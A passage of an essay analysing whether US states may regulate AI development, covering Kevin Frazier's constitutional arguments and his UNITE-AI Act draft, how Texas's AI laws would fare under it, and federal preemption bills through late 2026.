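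The legal conclusion is less secure. In *Ross*, four justices listed three choices for pork producers: meet the standard for every pig, separate the pigs bound for California, or leave the Californian market. They did not say that the law would have been invalid without the second choice. They relied on a 1978 case in which the Court upheld a Maryland law banning oil producers from running petrol stations in the state, which left those companies to sell part of their business or leave the local market. Frazier writes that one state's training rules would bind the country "assuming labs opt to comply", which he expects because California has so many users. An AI company that stays in California for its customers is in much the same position as the oil companies.

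Indivisible training is more useful to Frazier as evidence of a heavy burden under Pike balancing. Five justices thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden, and a laboratory forced to retrain a frontier model could probably show a larger one. But the court would also have to weigh the law's benefits, and Frazier's first principle weakens his case there, because a state gains more from a law that makes frontier models safer if the models are as dangerous as he says.

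### Disclosure, testing and filters

Many of the laws Frazier objects to do not regulate how models are trained. New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to publish safety protocols, answer to a new state office and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Frazier describes the act this way himself in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a July 2026 Cato Institute paper, but then argues that a developer cannot train models to satisfy New York, California and other states at once. None of those three duties requires a developer to train its models differently. A company can report the same incident to two states on different forms without changing its model.

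Frazier was more favourable to disclosure rules at the hearing. He called California's SB 53, then still a bill, the "least bad" state proposal on AI development. He considered its disclosures "a very positive step", but wanted Congress to require them instead. Kevin Kiley, a Californian Republican who favoured a national framework, also saw merit in the bill's incident reporting and transparency rules. In the Law360 article, Frazier and Thierer object that New York and California should not set national standards for laboratories outside their borders. This objection is about who makes the rule, so it would apply even to a rule that changed no models.

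Testing requirements are a harder case. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked Richards how a company with one model could comply if one state required no testing, another required tests in 27 specified areas and another required 35. Richards conceded that it would be "very challenging" and said he would welcome a reasonable federal statute. The company could still run every state's tests on the same model, so it would face delay and expense but would not need a second training run. Compliance with every state's law would be impossible only if one state required something that another prohibited.

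States can also regulate a model's output, which companies can often adjust after training by filtering answers or changing the standing instructions the model receives with each request. Goldsmith and Volokh point out that internet firms already vary content by users' location, for advertising as well as legal compliance. A chatbot company could use the same technology to refuse certain requests from Minnesota while answering them elsewhere.

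Some users can evade location-based filters by disguising their location, and developers lose control over the filters on models they let the public download. A filter may also be a poor remedy for bias that affects thousands of ordinary answers. When Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, it said compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining" its Grok model, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Even xAI did not present retraining as the only way to comply, since the options included extra guardrails as well as reweighting the training data.

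Colorado's law also shows that the line between development and use can be unclear. It mostly covered decisions such as hiring, which Frazier would normally leave to the states, yet a developer could plausibly say that it affected training. In Texas, HB 1709's ban on systems "capable of producing" unlawful sexual imagery might have forced a developer to change the model itself or withhold it from the state. But HB 149 requires intent, so a developer that does not seek a banned result has little reason to retrain its model.

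### When Congress has not acted

State legislators often justify AI laws by pointing to federal inaction. In The Regulatory Review, Frazier calls this a "savior complex" and cites the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who said the bill would protect people across the country and the world. In the National Law Review, Frazier had described the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law as "a feature, not a bug", because it gave the country time for a public debate.

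Frazier is right that a state gains no extra power when Congress fails to legislate, but states don't need permission from Congress to protect their own residents. State law ordinarily gives way only to federal legislation or to action that Congress has authorised, according to a blog essay from the Harvard Law Review. The dormant Commerce Clause is the main exception here, so he still has to show that a particular law fails the clause's tests.

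Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, used history to defend the states' role at the hearing. "Federalism is a patchwork", he said, and it would have made no sense to wipe out state laws on child labour or pollution before Congress had passed its own. Richards could not think of a precedent for suspending state laws without replacing them. Zoe Lofgren, a Californian Democrat, had criticised SB 1047, California's vetoed frontier-model bill, for overreaching on national security, but she too objected to preemption before Congress had a replacement ready. Darrell Issa, the Republican who chaired the hearing, agreed that preempting the states "without a solution" would be poorly received.

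But they were discussing what Congress should do, while Frazier's claim is about what courts may already do. His best authority is *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona*, a 1945 case about Arizona's limit of 14 passenger or 70 freight cars per train. Congress had considered regulating train length and chosen not to. The Supreme Court struck down the limit anyway, because railway companies would have had to break up and reassemble trains at the state's borders. If train length needed a single national rule, frontier AI might need one too.

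Frazier built on that case in his Cato paper. He concedes that *Ross* makes arguments from the dormant Commerce Clause "less compelling" and proposes an "obstruction doctrine" instead. Under it, courts would strike down state laws that close off national markets, divide a subject that needs one rule, or hinder an established federal effort. In a shorter piece, also titled *The Obstruction Doctrine* (2026), he says that no single source endorses this as a formal doctrine and that his research is at an early stage.

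The proposal depends heavily on the body of law it is meant to replace. Frazier replies that *Ross* questioned the balancing of moral benefits against economic costs, but not the principle of national uniformity. Goldsmith and Volokh, however, find it hard to see how a separate rule against inconsistent state regulation survives *Ross*, and note that every justice treated the train and truck cases as examples of Pike balancing. *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), which Frazier relies on, could also help a state that has good evidence that its AI law makes people safer. The Court struck down Iowa's limit on truck length because it found the claimed safety benefit illusory, but it also said that, without uniform federal standards, "some burdens associated with state safety regulations must be tolerated".

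### Court cases in 2026

The federal government was considering a similar argument by late 2025. The University of Texas School of Law reports that on 20 November, Politico published Frazier's comments on whether the White House could use the dormant Commerce Clause against state AI laws. But the Justice Department relied on the Equal Protection Clause when it joined xAI's case against Colorado on 24 April 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

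xAI did raise the Commerce Clause. It argued that Colorado's law covered any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the company had built it, and that the burden failed Pike balancing. The court never decided the point. On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement after xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked to suspend the case's deadlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado had repealed the law by the time Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported on it in July.

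California's law on training data is closer to Frazier's main concern. It requires AI companies to disclose what they used to train their models but does not tell them what to use. A federal district court refused to block the law, and in July 2026 California asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

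In September a federal judge also let Minnesota enforce its ban on AI tools that create nude images of real people, MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. The judge ruled against xAI mainly because it had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed, but the appeal is unlikely to settle whether a state may regulate how companies train AI, because the company's complaint relied only on the First Amendment and did not raise the Commerce Clause.

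## Frazier's proposed federal law and how Texas would fare under it

Congress could settle by statute much of what the courts have left open. In their May 2025 essay, Frazier and Thierer gave it two options. The first was express preemption of state AI laws, combined with a national standard. They wanted few exceptions, perhaps for policing and education, and thought Congress should take particular care to override state rules on commercial products. They argued that even one state's ban on pricing algorithms could have national effects. The second was a moratorium on state AI regulation while Congress studied the subject. They thought federal safety rules could come later, because such details were "secondary" to taking the power away from the states.

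On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of laws that single out AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Frazier and Thierer (2025) explained in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that it would have exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy and laws that treat AI like comparable technology. Texas could therefore have kept its sandbox, but probably not TRAIGA's bans or its disclosure rule for state agencies, which apply only to AI.

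Opponents objected that this would preempt state laws without providing protections in their place. Frazier and Thierer replied, as they had in May, that general laws would still cover AI. They added that Congress had restricted state taxes on internet access in 1998 without writing a replacement.

Senators shortened the moratorium to five years, exempted generally applicable laws and tied it to broadband funding, according to Bullock's *AI Federalism* (2025). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

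### The UNITE-AI Act

That September, Frazier published a narrower bill of his own, the Uniform National Innovation & Technology Enablement for AI Act (UNITE-AI Act), as a draft for comment. The bill depends on two definitions.

"AI innovation" means designing, training or distributing AI systems for general availability, including decisions about whether and how to release a model. Adapting a model for a particular local purpose does not normally count. "AI use" means applying a system to a specific activity within a state, such as hiring, policing or health care. It includes state duties on deployers and rules for the state's own agencies. A rule that effectively controls how companies train, build or distribute models for the national market is not a rule on use, even if the state calls it one.

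Under Frazier's proposal, no state or city could enact or enforce a rule on AI innovation that affects interstate commerce or reaches beyond the state for three years. His examples include training standards, licences for developers, limits on releasing models, and liability or safety-testing rules for advanced development.

State laws on AI use would survive if they served a traditional purpose such as protecting consumers or preventing discrimination. They could not regulate conduct outside the state, conflict with federal law or other states' lawful rules, or regulate innovation under the guise of regulating use. General laws, such as those on product liability, would also survive.

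In doubtful cases, a court would consider whether a state law's main aim was local, whether it required changes to a model's design or training, and how its interstate effects compared with its local benefits. The draft also defines an extraterritorial law partly by its "practical effect" on people outside the state. The Supreme Court rejected a similar constitutional rule in *Ross*, but Congress can write one into a statute.

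A state that wanted to enforce a barred rule could seek a waiver from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It would have to show a distinct local problem, explain why it had rejected narrower alternatives, and promise to measure the results. The rule would have to expire within 18 months unless the legislature renewed it under a new waiver. That deadline would be awkward in Texas, where the legislature holds a regular session only every two years.

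A state seeking a waiver would also have to show that its law will not force developers to change models in development in ways they cannot confine to that state. Frazier's main reason for the federal bar is that developers cannot confine changes in training to one state. A state might therefore get a waiver for a reporting duty, but it would be unlikely to get one for a rule on training, the kind of rule that most needs a waiver.

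Affected companies and individuals could challenge state laws in federal court, including in their home district. A San Francisco laboratory could sue Texas officials in California, for example. If it won, Texas would have to stop enforcing the law and pay the laboratory's legal fees, but not damages.

The bar would end after three years unless Congress extended it, and a commission would advise Congress beforehand. It is unclear what would then happen to the barred state laws. Under one clause, they would take effect again only through new federal or state legislation, so Texas could pass its law again. But a clause on waivers lets state regulation of innovation continue only if Congress "affirmatively provides for it".

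### Applying the draft to Texas

Frazier's draft mentions neither Texas bill. The table applies the draft's wording to the bills' main provisions, and the results are not Frazier's conclusions.

| Provision | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HB 1709: developers' duty of care and High-Risk Report | Barred for products sold nationally | Creates liability and paperwork for building AI systems |
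| HB 1709: ban on systems "capable of producing" unlawful sexual imagery | Barred | Could force a developer to change or withhold a model |
| HB 1709: deployers' yearly impact assessments | Saved | Applies to organisations using AI in Texas |
| HB 149: disclosure by state agencies | Saved | Concerns the state's own use of AI |
| HB 149: bans on deploying AI with harmful intent | Saved | Covers particular uses |
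| HB 149: bans on developing AI with harmful intent | Unclear | Covers development, but requires no change from most developers |
| HB 149: attorney general's demands for training-data descriptions | Unclear | Concerns training, but does not control it |
| Both bills: sandbox | Saved | Voluntary, and relaxes state rules |

Even the clearer results have exceptions. If a software firm built a screening tool for one Texas hospital chain, the work might count as local tailoring. Texas could then impose the developer duties that the draft would bar for the firm's standard product.

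The bans on developing AI with harmful intent are the hardest to classify. They explicitly cover development, and they apply only to AI, so Texas could not defend them as general laws. But a developer without a prohibited purpose would not have to change its training. Under the draft's test for doubtful cases, that suggests the bans regulate use. A court could also uphold the bans on deployment while striking down those on development.

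How the attorney general's demands would fare under Frazier's proposed law may depend on who receives them. A demand about a hiring tool, prompted by a Texas applicant's complaint, looks like regulation of use. A demand that a lab describe the training data for its general-purpose model is closer to regulation of innovation. Neither demand would require the company to train its model differently.

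The draft would also leave in place the kind of deployer duties that Frazier criticises as vague, because its test is what a state law regulates, not how clearly the law is written. HB 1709's duties for deployers, for example, relied on terms that he and Thierer had objected to, such as "reasonable care". A hospital chain operating in several states could still face a different vague standard in each.

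The chain might argue that the savings clause forbids such a law because it conflicts with other states' rules. But the draft does not define "conflict", and the chain could usually comply with both laws by following the stricter one. Frazier's draft therefore leaves states more power over commercial uses of AI than he and Thierer had wanted in May.

In a guest essay for Newsday, Frazier imagines a St. Louis start-up whose cancer-detection model never leaves the laboratory because a state imposes a "one-size-fits-all" bias requirement on automated decision systems. The draft would probably bar that requirement if the start-up had to meet it before releasing the model nationally, but allow it if hospitals had to meet it before using the model. In the second case, the start-up might still struggle to find customers.

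### Overlapping rules and missing standards

In discussing a later House proposal, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that many state AI laws do not neatly separate development from deployment. Some require developers to prepare documents before providing a system to the employers who will use it.

Splitting such a law can weaken the part that survives. HB 1709's High-Risk Report would have given deployers much of the information they needed for their impact assessments. If federal law barred the report but allowed the assessment, a hospital chain would still have to describe its screening tool's known limitations, but the developer would have no duty under the Texas law to disclose them. Large chains could demand the information by contract, but smaller buyers might lack the bargaining power.

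The draft also has no federal standards to replace the state rules it would bar. States could not require safety tests for advanced models, and the draft would not give NIST the power to require them either. General laws would still apply, as Frazier and Thierer said they would under the moratorium, but mostly after an injury had occurred. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a reply to their May essay that appears on the New York State Senate's website, accused them of exaggerating the costs of regulation and playing down the harm of having none.

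The historical evidence for Frazier's position is mixed. Charlie Bullock works at the Institute for Law & AI, where Frazier once held a fellowship. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock argues that Congress and the states have always divided authority over important new technologies gradually, and that Congress overrode specific kinds of state law only after deciding how it wanted to regulate. He reports that a Carnegie Endowment study reached similar conclusions, including that legislators don't need to settle the final division "all in one go".

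Frazier and Thierer cite the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. Bullock approves of that law but notes that it left much to the states, including damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences. Congress also had decades of experience with air travel by then.

Electricity is a better precedent for Frazier's dividing line. In 1935, Congress took charge of interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. That split resembles federal control of AI development and state control of its use. Congress acted after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, but it did so about fifty years after electricity first reached American homes.

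Bullock agrees that the federal government should ideally lead on frontier development, and accepts that premature state rules can do lasting harm. He disagrees with the breadth and timing of an approach like Frazier's. The draft's three-year limit, annual reports and review commission would give Congress chances to correct mistakes, but the draft would still override the states before Congress had chosen its own policy.

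### Frazier's proposals in 2026

In February 2026, Frazier published "AI Laws Need a Kill Switch" in National Review. According to the University of Texas School of Law, he argued that lawmakers were regulating a fast-changing industry too aggressively and that a "kill switch" would allow more flexibility. The idea resembles the expiry dates in his draft, which encouraged states to include them even in rules for AI use. In the essay accompanying the draft, he compared laws to zombies because both are "hard to kill".

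An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, but they may not have learned anything by then. An 18-month limit would end TRAIGA on 1 July 2027, possibly before its first enforcement case.

In August, Frazier posted a paper, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, on whether the United States could have a "FINRA for AI". The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), lists risks including cyberattacks, bioweapons, mass surveillance and models escaping human control. Frazier writes that recent British government testing strengthens the case that present safeguards leave these risks "inadequately mitigated".

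Frazier thinks the government lacks the expertise and speed to evaluate frontier models, and he sees a serious argument for giving private experts substantial regulatory authority. He does not endorse the idea, because audited self-regulation has often failed in similar ways and may face constitutional barriers.

The August paper changes Frazier's position on how urgently frontier AI needs oversight, but not his view that states should not provide it. He had argued for striking down state laws as recently as July. But in 2025 he had described the absence of a comprehensive federal AI law as an advantage, which is hard to reconcile with his new view that present safeguards are inadequate. The UNITE-AI Act would bar states for three years from requiring safety tests, with no federal requirement in their place, and his new assessment makes that gap more serious. The assessment matters less for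 TRAIGA, which has no special rules for frontier models.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would impose federal safety duties. For three years, it would also stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not from regulating their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

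The federal duties would fall mainly on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and hire federally licensed auditors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. State attorneys general could seek injunctions against violations.

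The House draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives, and leaves distribution to the states. Frazier's proposal defines innovation to include distribution for general availability, so Texas's ban on distributing chatbots that imitate children in sexual conversation would be safer under the House draft. Texas's bans on developing AI with harmful intent would be at risk under both.

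The attorney general's power to demand descriptions of training data would also remain in doubt. Trahan's office said the House draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Texas could reply that its demands follow individual complaints and do not impose a general duty to publish.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the House draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought its broad preemption would make it harmful on balance. He noted that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no firm precedent for interpreting it. Brad Carson, president of the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into a federal maximum.

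Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), it would preserve state laws on AI use and deployment, the protection of minors and states' own use of AI. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

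TRAIGA has no duties in those three areas, so the whole act would probably survive, including the provisions that Frazier's draft leaves in doubt. Even HB 1709's developer duties would probably have survived, because they concerned discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would override the frontier safety laws that Frazier criticises in California and New York, but would not prevent another state from copying HB 1709. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

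The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no later action as of September. That month, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported.

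Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). That makes Congress less likely to bar state laws without imposing federal safety duties, as Frazier's 2025 draft would.
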